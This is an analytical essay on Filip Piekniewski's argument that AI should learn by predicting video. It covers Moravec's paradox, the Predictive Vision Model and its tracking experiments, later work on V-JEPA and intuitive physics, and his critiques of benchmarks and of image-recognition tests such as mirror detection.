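# Filip Piekniewski on what AI needs: prediction, embodiment and Moravec's paradox

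## Moravec's paradox and the case for learning by prediction

Filip Piekniewski is a researcher in computer vision and robotics who has argued since 2016, mostly on his blog, that artificial intelligence should learn roughly as animals do, by watching the physical world and predicting what comes next. He came to this view through a series of disappointments. He recounts in *Who am I?* that he studied computer science in Toruń, Poland, took a doctorate at Warsaw University and in early 2010 joined Brain Corporation, which the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich was then starting. He worked on neuroscience-based models, then on robots, and was shocked by how hard it was to give a robot any relevant knowledge of its surroundings. In 2014 he and several colleagues applied to DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, and a year later they had $1 million to build a vision system on other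 principles. The group dispersed when the money ran out. By 2020 Piekniewski had moved through machine vision to cashierless stores. He defended the choice by arguing that a reviewer or an annoyed customer can reverse a wrong bill, unlike a car's collision with a parked fire engine, so a shop can make money with a system that is right 95% or 98% of the time.

### The paradox

The difficulty he met in robots was already known as Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described it in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, in a passage that Gurevich and Blass reprint in *On logic and generative AI* (2024). Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility.

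Moravec (1991) gives the history behind it in a later article, *The Universal Robot*. By 1965, computers were proving theorems, solving calculus problems and playing good checkers. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to such machines. The reasoning programs worked about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table, and often failed completely. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that ranked among the world's hundred best chess players, though a person had to type in the moves. Roboticists could build only a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving the pieces. Moravec estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times better than people at arithmetic and a million times worse at perception and controlling movement.

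Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Since the first multicelled animals appeared, about a billion years ago, competition has favoured those that could most quickly choose a correct action from inconclusive perceptions. The large sensory and motor regions of the human brain encode the results. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec calls it "the thinnest veneer of human thought", effective only because the older, mostly unconscious knowledge supports it. Seeing and walking feel easier than chess because everyone inherits excellent machinery for them but not for chess. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a bad guide to how hard it is to program.

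Moravec acknowledges in both texts that he offers this account in hindsight. It fits failures he had already seen, which is weaker support than a forecast would have been. The student in Gurevich and Blass's article, written as a dialogue, also resists the idea that deliberate thinking is not intrinsically difficult. But Piekniewski took up Moravec's observation, which does not depend on the explanation.

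Piekniewski differed from Moravec on the remedy. Moravec expected faster computers and patient work in robotics to close the gap, and he foresaw robots that would rehearse a task in an internal simulation before attempting it. A large community of researchers would have to build those simulators and fill them with details such as the expected shape of a kitchen counter or the force needed to turn a tap. Piekniewski in effect proposed that the machine learn its simulator from what it sees.

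### Labels and what they leave out

Image recognition in 2016 worked differently. A person labels each photograph with a word such as "airplane". A neural network (a program with many adjustable numbers, or parameters) guesses the label, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to reduce the difference between the guess and the label. After training on many photographs, the network should be able to label new ones. This is supervised learning. Its standard training material was ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and its standard test was the share of new photographs that a network classified correctly. Shuffling the photographs loses no information, because none of them shows what happened next in another.

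Piekniewski, Laurent and colleagues (2016) opened *Unsupervised Learning from Continuous Video in a Scalable Predictive Recurrent Network* with Moravec's paradox and complained that neither machine learning nor robotics had tackled it directly. Machine learning researchers had kept working on games, from checkers to chess to Go. ImageNet used pictures of the real world, but sorted them into adult categories. Their examples of images labelled "airplane" include a cockpit, the ground seen through a passenger window, an aircraft in pieces and the snacks served on board. A person can group these images only by knowing what airplanes are for, what happens in them and how they come apart. A network without that knowledge can only memorise textures that happen to accompany the word.

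The positive argument starts with a green basketball, which the researchers filmed rolling across the floor of a room lit by an open window. They then cut the ball out of successive frames. Its colour ranges from blue-green to yellow-green, shadow and reflected light change its apparent shape, and motion blur briefly removes its texture. Anyone watching the film sees one ball throughout, but a classifier that receives the cut-outs one at a time, with no information about earlier frames, has to find a rule that groups them. It has to do the same for every other object that rolls, turns or passes into shade.

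Labeling these effects by hand would require a training set that covers each object under each light, at each angle and speed. Piekniewski and colleagues argue that because the effects combine, the number of examples needed to separate such tangled categories can easily exceed what anyone could collect and label. Piekniewski added in 2020 that people do not label much of what vision handles, because they do not notice it and have no everyday words for it. Examples include which object casts a given shadow and which of two adjoining surfaces an edge belongs to.

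Video supplies the missing answers at no cost. Suppose a network receives the frame at time *t*, written *x*(*t*), and must produce a forecast *f*(*x*(*t*)) of the next one. A fraction of a second later the next frame arrives, and the prediction error is simply

*e*(*t*+1) = *x*(*t*+1) − *f*(*x*(*t*)).

Training reduces this error, just as supervised training reduces the gap between guess and label, but nobody has to supply labels. Researchers now call this self-supervised learning; the 2016 paper used the older word "unsupervised". To predict how the ball will roll into shadow, the network must register in some form that the ball will keep rolling and that its surface will darken. In *Predictive Vision in a nutshell*, Piekniewski describes the scheme as associating present inputs with their future values, so that the system can train and operate at the same time.

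Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning whom Gurevich and Blass quote, estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours. He estimated that about 10^15 bytes have reached the child's visual cortex in that time, roughly fifty times the text used to train a large language model of the time. Bytes are a crude measure because most of what reaches the eye repeats what reached it a moment before.

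That repetition also reveals a weakness in the argument. A network can predict most of the next frame by copying the current one, and the regularities that matter, such as the shadow's edge or a ball about to emerge from behind a chair, may account for little of the remaining error. Piekniewski objected to training on labels in 2020 because a network has a limited number of parameters, and training uses them for whatever reduces the error most. The same objection applies to prediction. Training on prediction favors learning the regularities in video to some extent, but how much depends on how the error is measured and how the network is built. The group tried to address this problem with the Predictive Vision Model, the network it built on the argument for prediction.

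### Statistics and dynamics

Piekniewski made the case more generally in a series of blog posts in November 2016. One of them, *Statistics and dynamics* (Piekniewski, 2016), contrasted two ways of thinking. A statistician assumes little about how the data arose, collects many samples and estimates what usually goes with what. Someone studying dynamics tries to write down equations of motion, which give the next state of a system from its present state, and can then work from very few samples. He gave the example of weather forecasting, where people use equations rather than a table of past weather when the equations are known. He placed ImageNet wholly on the side of statistics because it represents reality as frozen moments.

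He illustrates the difference with an object lit by a lamp from the left. A system that has learned how illumination works can separate the object from the light falling on it, and will recognise the object when the lamp moves. A system that has only learned which pixels go with which label needs to see the object lit from both left and right, and still has no guidance when the light comes from above. Piekniewski (2016), in *Learning physics is the way to go*, concedes in a footnote that a machine must learn its physics from statistics too. The gain is that what it learns about shadow from one set of objects then carries over to objects it has never seen.

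The concession shifts the argument from an opposition between two kinds of mathematics to the question of what a trained network ends up representing. Piekniewski himself proposes using statistics to build the model of dynamics. He then has to explain why a large network trained on labels, or on anything else without direct exposure to physics, would not arrive at the same model. His reason is practical. He writes that such a system might manage it in theory, with an astronomical amount of data. He did not say how much data that would be, and much of the later dispute about language models depends on the answer.

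### Why reactive systems look good enough

Piekniewski (2016), in *Reactive vs Predictive AI*, uses driving to explain why systems that don't predict performed so well. Engineers in 2016 were training networks to map the camera image straight to a steering command, because human drivers appear to do the same. Piekniewski proposed that this appearance is misleading. The brain may forecast the next 20 seconds or so, generate several possible courses of action, discard those that lead to danger, pick a favourable one and only then issue the command for the present instant. An observer would see only an image go in and a movement come out. On a quiet freeway, the next 20 seconds are so regular that the present image nearly determines the right command, so a network that merely reacts will imitate the driver well.

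The reactive system will fail on the commands that depend on what is about to happen. These are rare, so they barely affect the average score, but the driver's life depends on them. Piekniewski says in this post that the reactive system succeeds 99% of the time, and in his summary a few days later he puts it at 90% of motor commands. Both figures are stand-ins for "most" rather than measurements. His point holds for any figure below 100%, because a single failure can end an otherwise good drive in a crash.

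An average score hides rare disasters as a matter of arithmetic, but it is a hypothesis that only a system with an explicit forecast can avoid them. Piekniewski presents the 20-second horizon as a hypothesis too. His own reasoning can also be used against the need for an explicit forecast. If a brain that predicts may look from outside like a device that reacts, then a network with some memory of recent frames, trained only to output commands, might come to predict internally while looking purely reactive. Piekniewski doubted this because nobody was training such networks to know how the world works. That is a fair reason for doubt, but it falls well short of showing that it cannot happen.

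LeCun also looked to prediction. In a lecture at Carnegie Mellon that same November, he said the next important frontier was learning "forward models", which predict what the world will do. *PVM on the GPU (dev update)* collects Piekniewski's comments on the lecture with his other posts from the period.

### The objection from chaos

One difficulty with learning by prediction is that much of the world cannot be predicted. Piekniewski raises this himself in the post on learning physics, where he says that everything interacts with everything else, no two trees are identical, and a good part of reality behaves like a system at the edge of chaos, where small differences grow into large ones. It is therefore unclear why a machine should be trained on a task at which it must fail.

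Piekniewski answers that order and disorder occur together at different scales. A desk and an office stay the same from one minute to the next, while the vortices in a stirred cup of tea keep changing. Nobody could compute the path of a falling leaf, but the leaf will end up on the ground, and its path does not matter because it is light and harmless. An agent therefore has to work at several scales at once, extracting what is regular at each and ignoring the rest.

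This is a persuasive description of what a capable animal does, but it is less complete as a recipe for training. The prediction error defined above adds up differences across the whole image, so the fluttering leaf counts as much as an equal number of pixels belonging to an approaching car. Nothing in the goal of predicting the next frame identifies the leaf as harmless, so something else must, either a limit on what the network can store or a different prediction target.

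### Whether brains learn this way

Piekniewski appeals to the brain, though he says he is somewhat sceptical about how much biology can teach engineers. He notes that the cortex is full of feedback connections, which run from later stages of processing to earlier ones and seem to outnumber the forward connections. Some run from hearing to the primary visual cortex, which makes sense if hearing a bang helps the brain anticipate the sight of an explosion. Piekniewski and colleagues add that most visual learning in early childhood is clearly unsupervised. This evidence is compatible with learning by prediction but does not favour it over other explanations. Feedback might equally serve to direct attention or to clean up a noisy view of the present.

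Piekniewski acknowledges that the group's main inspiration from this field was a paper on predictive brains by the philosopher Andy Clark. One way to test the idea is to train an artificial network to predict natural film and then compare its units with cells in the visual cortex. Finding units that respond best to edges at a particular orientation, as many cells in primary visual cortex do, would be only weak support. Bruno Olshausen and David Field obtained such units in 1996 without any prediction over time, by training a network to describe still photographs with few active units for each picture. Even a perfect match would not establish that the brain develops its cells' preferences by correcting its predictions during life, because the test compares only the end results.

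Recordings from living animals could give more direct evidence about the mechanism. A neuron that responds to the difference between expected and actual input would be a sign of prediction, but it would not show whether the cortex learns from that signal. An animal's expectations also come partly from its own movements. When it turns its head, it can expect the scene to shift, whereas a network processing recorded video has no movements of its own to base predictions on.

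Moravec's explanation raises a harder problem for the analogy. If a billion years of evolution have stored knowledge of the world in the sensory and motor regions of the brain, then some of what a one-year-old seems to have learned quickly from experience is inherited. Moravec said his future robots would also need instinctive knowledge, which took millions of years to evolve in people. A network that starts with random parameters and a stream of video has to learn by prediction both what the child learns and whatever knowledge the child was born with.

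## The Predictive Vision Model of 2016 and the question of what to predict

A single network that forecasts whole images becomes unmanageable as the images get larger. Piekniewski and colleagues therefore built the Predictive Vision Model (PVM) from many small, identical predictors. Each one forecasts a small piece of the image, so the model can handle larger images by adding more predictors.

### One unit, step by step

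At each time step *t*, a unit receives a list of numbers called its signal, *P*(*t*). For a unit at the bottom of the network, these are the pixel values of one patch of the image. The unit computes three more lists of the same length:

- the running average, *I*(*t*) = τ·*I*(*t*−1) + (1−τ)·*P*(*t*), where τ sets how slowly the past fades;
- the latest change, *D*(*t*) = ½ + (*P*(*t*) − *P*(*t*−1))/2;
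- the last prediction error, *E*(*t*) = ½ + (*P\**(*t*) − *P*(*t*))/2, where *P\**(*t*) is the forecast the unit made one step earlier.

Halving each difference and adding ½ keeps every value between 0 and 1. If the unit predicted 0.7 for a pixel and the actual value was 0.5, the entry in *E* is 0.6. The fifth input is the context, *C*, which other units computed at the previous step.

The unit joins the five lists and squeezes them through a narrow hidden layer, *H*, from which it makes its next forecast:

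*H* = σ(*W*_h·[*P*; *D*; *I*; *E*; *C*])

*P\** = σ(*W*_p·*H*)

Here *W*_h and *W*_p are tables of adjustable weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *H* is much shorter than the input, so it cannot hold everything, and the unit has to keep what helps it forecast. Each time a new signal arrives, the unit adjusts both tables to reduce the squared difference between its forecast and that signal.

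### From tiles to a scene

The published version cuts an image of 96×96 pixels into 256 tiles of 6×6 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each tile supplies 108 numbers. The signal and the three lists derived from it make 432 numbers, the context adds roughly 200, and the hidden layer compresses them all into 49.

The unit sends those 49 numbers to the rest of the network. The second layer has 64 units, each of which receives the numbers from four units below it, 196 in all, and forecasts those numbers instead of pixels. Further layers of 16, 9, 4 and 1 units repeat the arrangement, so the single unit at the top covers the whole scene very coarsely.

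Messages also travel sideways and downward as context. Each unit receives context from its nearest neighbours, so when a ball is about to roll out of one tile, the unit responsible for the next tile can anticipate it. Units also send context down to the units that feed them, and the top unit sends its message to all the others, which helps with events that affect every tile at once, such as a change in lighting. Piekniewski argues that this feedback can do no serious harm because a unit learns to ignore context that does not improve its predictions.

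Learning from local errors also avoids the vanishing gradient, a common problem in training deep networks. Training usually starts from one error at the output and passes a correction back through every layer. The slope of σ is never more than ¼, so six sigmoid layers can shrink the correction by a factor of 4096 or more, unless large weights compensate. In PVM every unit has its own error, and the correction passes through only that unit's two tables of weights.

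The drawback is that units do not learn to keep information that only other units can use. If a detail of a ball's surface would help a higher layer recognise the ball but does not help the unit below predict its own tile, predictive training does not train the lower unit to keep it.

### Three experiments

A low prediction error does not show that a network has learned anything useful, so the group also tested PVM on object tracking. In the launch post, *PVM is out*, Piekniewski called tracking "just something we can measure" and said the right measure for such systems was still an open question. For this task, each unit has a second output, the readout, which marks where in its area the target appears. The group trained the readouts on boxes people had drawn around the target. A short program then averaged the readouts of all layers and put a box around the peak.

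In the first experiment the group trained one network each to track a green basketball, a stop sign and a face. It trained them on 38 minutes of film and tested them on 60 minutes of different film. The success score measures how well the tracker's box overlaps the human-drawn box, averaged over all overlap thresholds. The accuracy score, which the group devised, is the share of frames in which the centre of the tracker's box falls inside the human-drawn box, or in which the tracker correctly classifies the target as absent.

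| Target | PVM, Accuracy | Best rival, Accuracy | PVM, Success | Best rival, Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green ball | 0.895 | 0.492 (colour tracker) | 0.559 | 0.320 (colour tracker) |
| Stop sign | 0.894 | 0.713 (Struck) | 0.565 | 0.477 (Struck) |
| Face | 0.909 | 0.804 (TLD) | 0.634 | 0.602 (Struck) |

PVM leads in every comparison, but by much less on Success than on Accuracy, and its Success lead for the face is only 0.032. Part of the difference arises because Struck, an established general tracker, never reports that its target is missing. On the stop-sign film, PVM gained 9.7 points by correctly reporting that the sign was absent, about half of its 18-point lead in Accuracy. Accuracy is a reasonable metric because a robot needs to detect when its target is gone, but it includes an ability that Struck was not built to have.

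The comparison was uneven in other ways too. The group filmed its own dataset and ran all the trackers at PVM's low resolution. Struck and TLD were general trackers, briefly primed on the target at the start of a clip, while PVM had trained for 95 million steps on thousands of labelled frames of the same kind of target. In the ball-tracking test, PVM's best rival was a simple colour matcher that the group had written as a check. The result shows that PVM can learn to follow a familiar object through lens flare and sudden darkness, but not that it is a better general tracker.

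The first experiment also does not show what prediction contributed, because errors from the labelled readout changed the hidden layers too. In the second experiment, the group therefore trained one network on unlabelled video alone for 50 million steps, using film of all three targets and of its offices. It then froze the predictive part and trained only the readout, for up to a million steps. Tracking was somewhat worse than in the first experiment but in many cases still better than that of the rivals. Piekniewski and colleagues concluded that most of the necessary learning had happened without labels.

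That conclusion needs a control they did not report, namely the same network frozen before any training. Even with random weights, PVM would combine each tile with its recent changes and with messages from elsewhere in the image, and a trained readout might extract a lot of useful information from that mixture. Without the control, we can't tell how much of the tracking came from learned prediction rather than from the wiring. The group also left measuring the effect of sideways and downward feedback, the design's most distinctive feature, to future work.

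In the third experiment, a simulated robot had 20 seconds to bump into a green ball 50 to 100 centimetres away in a realistically lit virtual room. A conventional controller steered the robot towards the centre of the box that PVM supplied. The group tested versions of the tracker trained for 100,000 to 95 million steps, with 309 trials for each data point. Longer training led to more successful approaches. A real robot in the office also reached its ball, but the group gave no success rate.

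This is good evidence that the tracker works in new surroundings, since it had trained only on hand-held video. It does not show whether the network can learn through a body, because the group had switched learning off. The robot's movements changed what the camera saw but did not train the network.

### A camera that disturbed its own predictions

Todd Hylton, one of PVM's authors, continued the work with Michael Hazoglou at the University of California San Diego. In *Saccadic Predictive Vision Model with a Fovea* (2018), they rewrote PVM for graphics cards and showed it only a small window of each film. The window moved towards the area where the network's prediction error was highest. In 1,000 trials on film of a small car crossing a carpet, a version with finer tiles at the centre of the window kept detailed objects in view for longer. Using fine tiles across the whole window brought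 no such benefit, so the advantage came from the contrast between a sharp centre and a coarse edge.

*Integrating Motion into Vision Models for Better Visual Prediction* (Hazoglou and Hylton, 2019) reports that when PVM was mounted on a real, motorised camera, each turn of the camera produced prediction errors, which triggered another turn. The camera often got stuck in loops, such as swinging endlessly between two tables. To fix this, Hazoglou and Hylton used the motor angles to calculate how each turn would shift the image, and applied that shift before PVM made its prediction. Prediction improved substantially, and the camera was much less prone to loops. Very fast turns remained difficult because PVM could not predict what lay outside the field of view.

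The published PVM had no input describing its own movements, and it needed one as soon as it controlled a camera. The engineers supplied the geometry by hand, so the experiment does not show whether the network could have learned it.

### What counts as a good forecast

In 2020 Piekniewski questioned PVM's training objective. He still thought prediction over time was promising, but found it unclear what would count as predicting a video frame well. Frames are very high-dimensional, and measuring distances between such objects is a long-standing problem. He thought the field had to rethink what it was trying to optimise.

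A striped shirt illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the stripes alternate between black (0) and white (1), and a network predicts them perfectly except that they are one stripe too far to the left. Every pixel is wrong by 1, so the average squared error is 1. A network that predicts a uniform grey of 0.5 is wrong by only 0.5 at each pixel, so its average squared error is 0.25. By this measure the grey prediction is four times better, even though it doesn't show the shirt.

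Uncertainty has a similar effect. If a ball behind a chair may come out on either side, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is a faint ball on both sides. *Evaluating Predictive Coding Video Prediction Algorithm, Prednet, For Evidence Of Structure Learning* (Ledbetter, 2024) discusses this averaging in PredNet, a related network that also learns by predicting the next frame. PredNet learned from simple animations that crosses move down and ellipses move right, and in the simplest task its squared error was 92% lower than the error from copying the previous frame. Yet it drew blurred borders where part of a shape had been hidden, and sometimes cut off the arm of a cross after two shapes had overlapped. Pixel prediction can teach a network some structure, but the squared error is a poor guide to how much it has learned.

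### Predicting representations instead of pixels

One response is to predict a learned summary of the video, called a representation, instead of its pixels. V-JEPA, a video network from Meta, does this for the missing part of a video. Quanta Magazine (2025) gives the example of a street scene, where the aim is to represent the cars without also having to reproduce the leaves on the trees, which would address the problem of the fluttering leaf.

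Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, describe the method. The program hides part of a video, leaving a visible part *x* and a hidden part *y*. An encoder network *f* turns *x* into a representation, and a predictor network *p* uses it to estimate the representation of *y*. Training reduces

*L* = ‖*p*(*f*(*x*)) − *f̄*(*y*)‖₁,

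the sum of the absolute differences between the estimate and the target. The target comes from *f̄*, a copy of the encoder whose weights follow those of *f* slowly. If the encoder could set its own target freely, it could represent every video by the same numbers and predict them perfectly. The slowly changing copy helps to prevent this.

PVM's upper layers also predict learned codes. But each lower unit learned its code by predicting its own input, which was pixels in the bottom layer, and received no error from the layer above. In V-JEPA, the encoder and predictor train together, so the encoder can drop details that the predictor cannot estimate. This answers part of Piekniewski's doubt, but some details that are hard to predict are important, such as whether a child will run into the road.

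Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA with a method from research on infants. They show the network two matched videos, one possible and one impossible, in which, for example, a ball rolls behind a screen and never reappears. At each moment the network predicts the representation of the coming frames, and the researchers treat its prediction error as a measure of surprise. They count the network as correct if the error is larger for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%. V-JEPA scored 98% on a test called IntPhys, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, without training on these tasks. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks.

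PVM's second experiment lacked a control like these untrained networks. In one GRASP category, about whether objects have support, the untrained networks averaged 58% while V-JEPA reached 98%. An untrained network can therefore beat chance when a test contains superficial clues, and the researchers could subtract that advantage from V-JEPA's score.

The results support learning from unlabelled video more strongly than they support learning by forecasting. V-JEPA trains by filling in blocks hidden for the whole length of a clip, and forecasts the future only during the test. When Garrido and colleagues also hid the last quarter of each training clip, so that the network had to forecast during training, its score fell slightly. The comparison with VideoMAEv2 does not isolate the effect of predicting representations instead of pixels, because the two networks also differed in their training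 data and in other details of the task.

### Harder tests of intuitive physics

A few months later, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, introduced a harder test with photorealistic scenes in which objects pass out of sight, often because the camera moves. V-JEPA fell from 98.3% on the old test to 53.75%, the same score as VideoMAEv2. The newer V-JEPA 2 reached 57.5%, and people 96.4%. V-JEPA's near-perfect score on simple animations had been a poor guide to its performance in more natural scenes, and most of the advantage of predicting representations rather than pixels had disappeared.

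A low score may also mean that surprise is a poor measure of what a network has learned. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) tests trained readouts on the same benchmark. With a readout that can compare moments in time, V-JEPA 2 scored 78.4 and VideoMAE, an earlier pixel-trained network, scored 76.5. All the published scores are multiples of 1/51, which suggests that the test had 51 items and the two networks differed by one item. Simpler readouts did much worse on both networks. Pixel training seems able to leave about as much usable information in a network as representation training, though a readout trained on labelled answers may itself have learned part of the task.

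Two further studies examine what produces the surprise. Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026), in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, mirrored videos, turned them upside down or played them backwards. Mirroring leaves the physics intact, whereas the other two changes make falling or moving objects behave impossibly. On GRASP, V-JEPA's surprise depended on whether the physics was possible. On IntPhys, where it had scored 98%, it showed surprise at the mirrored videos but not at the others. Its success there may therefore depend more on familiar patterns of motion than on physics.

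In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) checked whether the surprise occurs at the place and time of the impossible event. For a V-JEPA trained on video from cameras worn by young children, accuracy on one property, object continuity, fell from about 80% over the whole image to 54% at the event, so much of its apparent success had come from elsewhere in the picture. A larger V-JEPA trained on two million ordinary videos was slightly more accurate at the event (73%) than over the whole image (68%), so the problem does not affect every model equally.

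Child's-eye video can also test whether networks have simply been trained on the wrong material. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, Legris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on such recordings and report that it performed comparably to leading models on IntPhys 2 with 0.01% as much data. Since those models score close to chance on this test, matching them with so little video is a modest achievement, and it does not suggest that a child's viewpoint is what the networks lack. To explain V-JEPA's poor results on collisions and on solid objects blocking one another, Garrido and colleagues had suggested that a system may have to handle objects itself to learn how they interact.

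## The ten postulates and the case against static benchmarks, 2018 to 2020

By 2018 Piekniewski thought that computer vision was measuring the wrong things as well as training on the wrong material. In June of that year, after his post about an AI winter had spread widely, he condensed his position into ten postulates in *Rebooting AI*. He lists them separately, but they form a single argument that starts with the definition of intelligence and ends with a proposal for how machines should learn.

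### From Turing's test to autonomy

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if its written conversation could pass for a person's. Piekniewski objects that this turns intelligence into success at a verbal game and makes people the judges. Dogs, elephants and rodents would fail, though he considers them very intelligent. He thinks intelligence should instead be judged by how well a creature adjusts to reality, because creatures that fail to adjust die.

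This is a little unfair to Turing, who offered conversation as a way to recognise intelligence and did not require every intelligent creature to talk. His examiner can also change the subject at any moment, so the game is less fixed than chess. But Piekniewski is right in his main complaint, that a field that looks for intelligence in conversation will give little credit to a machine with the skills of a rat.

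He then turns to games in general, writing that reality is "an infinite collection of games with ever changing rules" and that intelligence evolved to cope with the changes. The ability to play chess is a side effect. Being good at chess does not imply being able to cope with changing rules, so a machine that beats everyone at a game with fixed rules is almost no help in building one that can. In *AI and the ludic fallacy*, Piekniewski (2016) had already used the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb's name for the mistake of treating reality like a game. People commit the ludic fallacy when they study a model world whose rules they know, then apply their conclusions to the real one and forget what they assumed. Piekniewski calls Moravec's paradox the central problem of AI because, in his view, the simplest piece of reality is more complex than the most complex game.

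The laws of physics, however, never change. Long before hearing of Newton, a child knows that an apple will fall. Piekniewski again argues that labelled photographs cannot teach such things, and adds that people notice a missing piece of common sense only when its absence makes a robot do something stupid. He therefore returns to temporal prediction and calls the Predictive Vision Model a step in that direction "but certainly not the last step".

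The final postulate separates automation from autonomy. Automation takes over work that people can describe in words, as spreadsheets replaced paper accounting. Autonomy means coping with situations that nobody foresaw, and Piekniewski treats it as nearly a synonym for intelligence. He classes almost everything called AI in 2018 as automation. Image recognition fits that definition poorly, because people can recognise a cat but cannot state the rules they use to do it. The distinction works better if it is based on how a system handles situations outside its training data.

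It also makes progress hard to measure, because once researchers publish a test of unforeseen situations, developers can prepare for them. Piekniewski wants a framework for measuring progress in machines that cannot talk. He finds promising ideas in non-equilibrium thermodynamics, the physics of systems through which energy keeps flowing, but he does not turn them into a score.

He says he mainly cares what to build, and he leaves open many questions about how to build it. He expects future systems to combine innate and learned abilities, and considers the choice between learned and hand-designed features a false dichotomy. Digital hardware is simple and available, analog hardware uses less power, and circuits that communicate in brief spikes are closer to biology. He has no strong preference among them, and sees no strong evidence that intelligence needs quantum computing.

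### What a benchmark score leaves out

Piekniewski makes several complaints about benchmarks, and the evidence for them varies. One is that researchers reuse the same tests. In 2016 he and his colleagues warned of "meta-overfitting", in which a whole field gradually adapts its methods to one set of test pictures. Chance alone can produce some of this effect. On a test of 10,000 pictures, the score of a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. If 500 such models made their errors independently, the best published score would be about 1.2 points too high through luck.

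Later evidence supports only part of the complaint. The blogger levon003 (2025), in *train test split*, recounts how Ben Recht and colleagues built a new test set by the same process as ImageNet's and ran years of published models on it. The old test set was surprisingly good for comparing models. But *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* reports that every model scored lower on the new pictures, while people did equally well on both sets. So the old scores exaggerated what the models could do, but the competition's results were not random.

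A second complaint is that labels such as "airplane" for a tray of snacks depend on knowledge that is not in the picture. ImageNet's categories can also make machines look better than they are. In *Just how close are we to solving vision?*, Piekniewski (2016) ran two leading networks on video from his street and office. They often got the gist of a scene right but made mistakes that no person would make. He attributed reports of "superhuman" vision to ImageNet's many dog breeds, since few people can tell a Staffordshire bullterrier from an Irish terrier. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* supports his explanation. On the 590 object categories, which exclude living things, people beat the best model by 4% on the old pictures and 11% on the new ones.

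His third postulate is that models may work for the wrong reasons, and his favourite evidence is the adversarial example, a picture altered to fool a network. An attacker leaves the network's weights alone and adjusts the picture *x* instead, repeating

*x* ← *x* + η·∇ₓ log *p*(*c* | *x*),

where *p*(*c* | *x*) is the probability the network gives to a wrong category *c*, the gradient ∇ₓ shows how each pixel affects it, and η is a small step size. Often nobody can see the difference, but the network reports the wrong category with great confidence. Piekniewski (2016), in *Adversarial red flag*, tried this himself and concluded that such networks respond to disconnected textures, with no regard for how a scene fits together in space.

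The diagnosis was partly right, but it does not show that labels are to blame. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, researchers painted irrelevant textures over training pictures to make networks rely on shape, and performance improved, so better training pictures can correct some of the fault. The attack also needs only a gradient, which a network trained by prediction has too. Piekniewski himself suspected the cause was the one-way flow of information through these networks.

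Scores can also measure something the user does not want. In *Problems with measuring performance in Machine Learning*, Piekniewski (2017) scores two programs on a photograph with 51 labelled lemons. He uses intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the program's outline and the human one overlap, divided by the total area the two cover. The first program scores 0.909 and the second 0.119. But the customer wants to count lemons to estimate a harvest, and the first program finds 39 while the second finds 47.

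In the same post he returns to the rare disasters that an average score can hide. His example is a car that drives 99 miles in good weather and one in fog. One vision program scores 0.95 on each clear mile and 0 in the fog, where the car hits a truck, while another scores 0.80 throughout. The first has the higher average, 0.94, but only the second completes the trip safely. This is a strong objection to averaging but a weaker one to benchmarks as such, since a tester can report the crash separately or give it more weight. Piekniewski knew that engineers could rebalance the data by hand, but he compared this to babysitting the algorithm.

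### "Just test"

In a Twitter exchange that Piekniewski quoted in February 2018, Ilya Sutskever, a leading deep learning researcher, said there was no need to argue about which approach leads to intelligence, because one could build the systems and test which was "obviously more intelligent". Piekniewski asked whether that phrase meant a better fit to existing datasets or skill at yet another Atari game.

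Piekniewski then proposed his own tests and wrote that a system able to pass them would be "obviously more intelligent" than anything available. He borrowed the phrase from Sutskever with some irony, but he also accepted that tests can show that one system is more intelligent than another. He disagreed with Sutskever about which tests to use. Piekniewski wanted tasks that people find trivial, that depend on how light and objects interact, and that no existing dataset covered. He chose finding mirrors, matching shadows to objects and counting the lamps that light a scene. In 2020 he added detecting an axis of reflection within an image.

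### Mirrors

In the mirror test, a system must first say whether a picture contains a mirror. Piekniewski wrote in 2018 that "NO system" could deal with it. That was probably true, but hardly anyone had tried. Yang, Mei and colleagues, who built the first large mirror dataset for *Where Is My Mirror?* (2019), knew of only two earlier attempts, both in 3D scanning. One relied on a user to mark the mirrors by hand, and the other on a tag attached to the scanner.

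Yang and colleagues took 4,018 photographs of mirrors, outlined the mirrors by hand and trained a network called MirrorNet to reproduce the outlines. On 955 test pictures, with mirrors that did not appear in the training pictures, MirrorNet reached an intersection over union (IoU) of 78.95%. The best competing method, trained on the same pictures, reached 73.21%. Simply marking the places where mirrors usually hang gave 30.83%.

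This is progress on locating mirrors, but it does not address Piekniewski's original question of whether a program can tell if a picture contains one. Every picture in the dataset contains a mirror, so a program that always answered "yes" would be right every time. Piekniewski also believed that people recognise the geometry of reflection. MirrorNet detects abrupt changes of colour, texture and content at the mirror's edge, but nothing in its design checks that the contents of the mirror match the room.

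Piekniewski suspected in 2020 that a network would have to see a mirror in several frames to recognize it. Shen, Wen and colleagues (2026) provide some support in *MVMD*. They gave a network three views of each scene, because reflections shift differently from the room as the camera moves. The network beat single-image methods, which often confuse mirrors with windows, doors and picture frames, by up to 11.1% in IoU. It still learned from mirror outlines, so the gain shows the value of several views rather than of learning by prediction.

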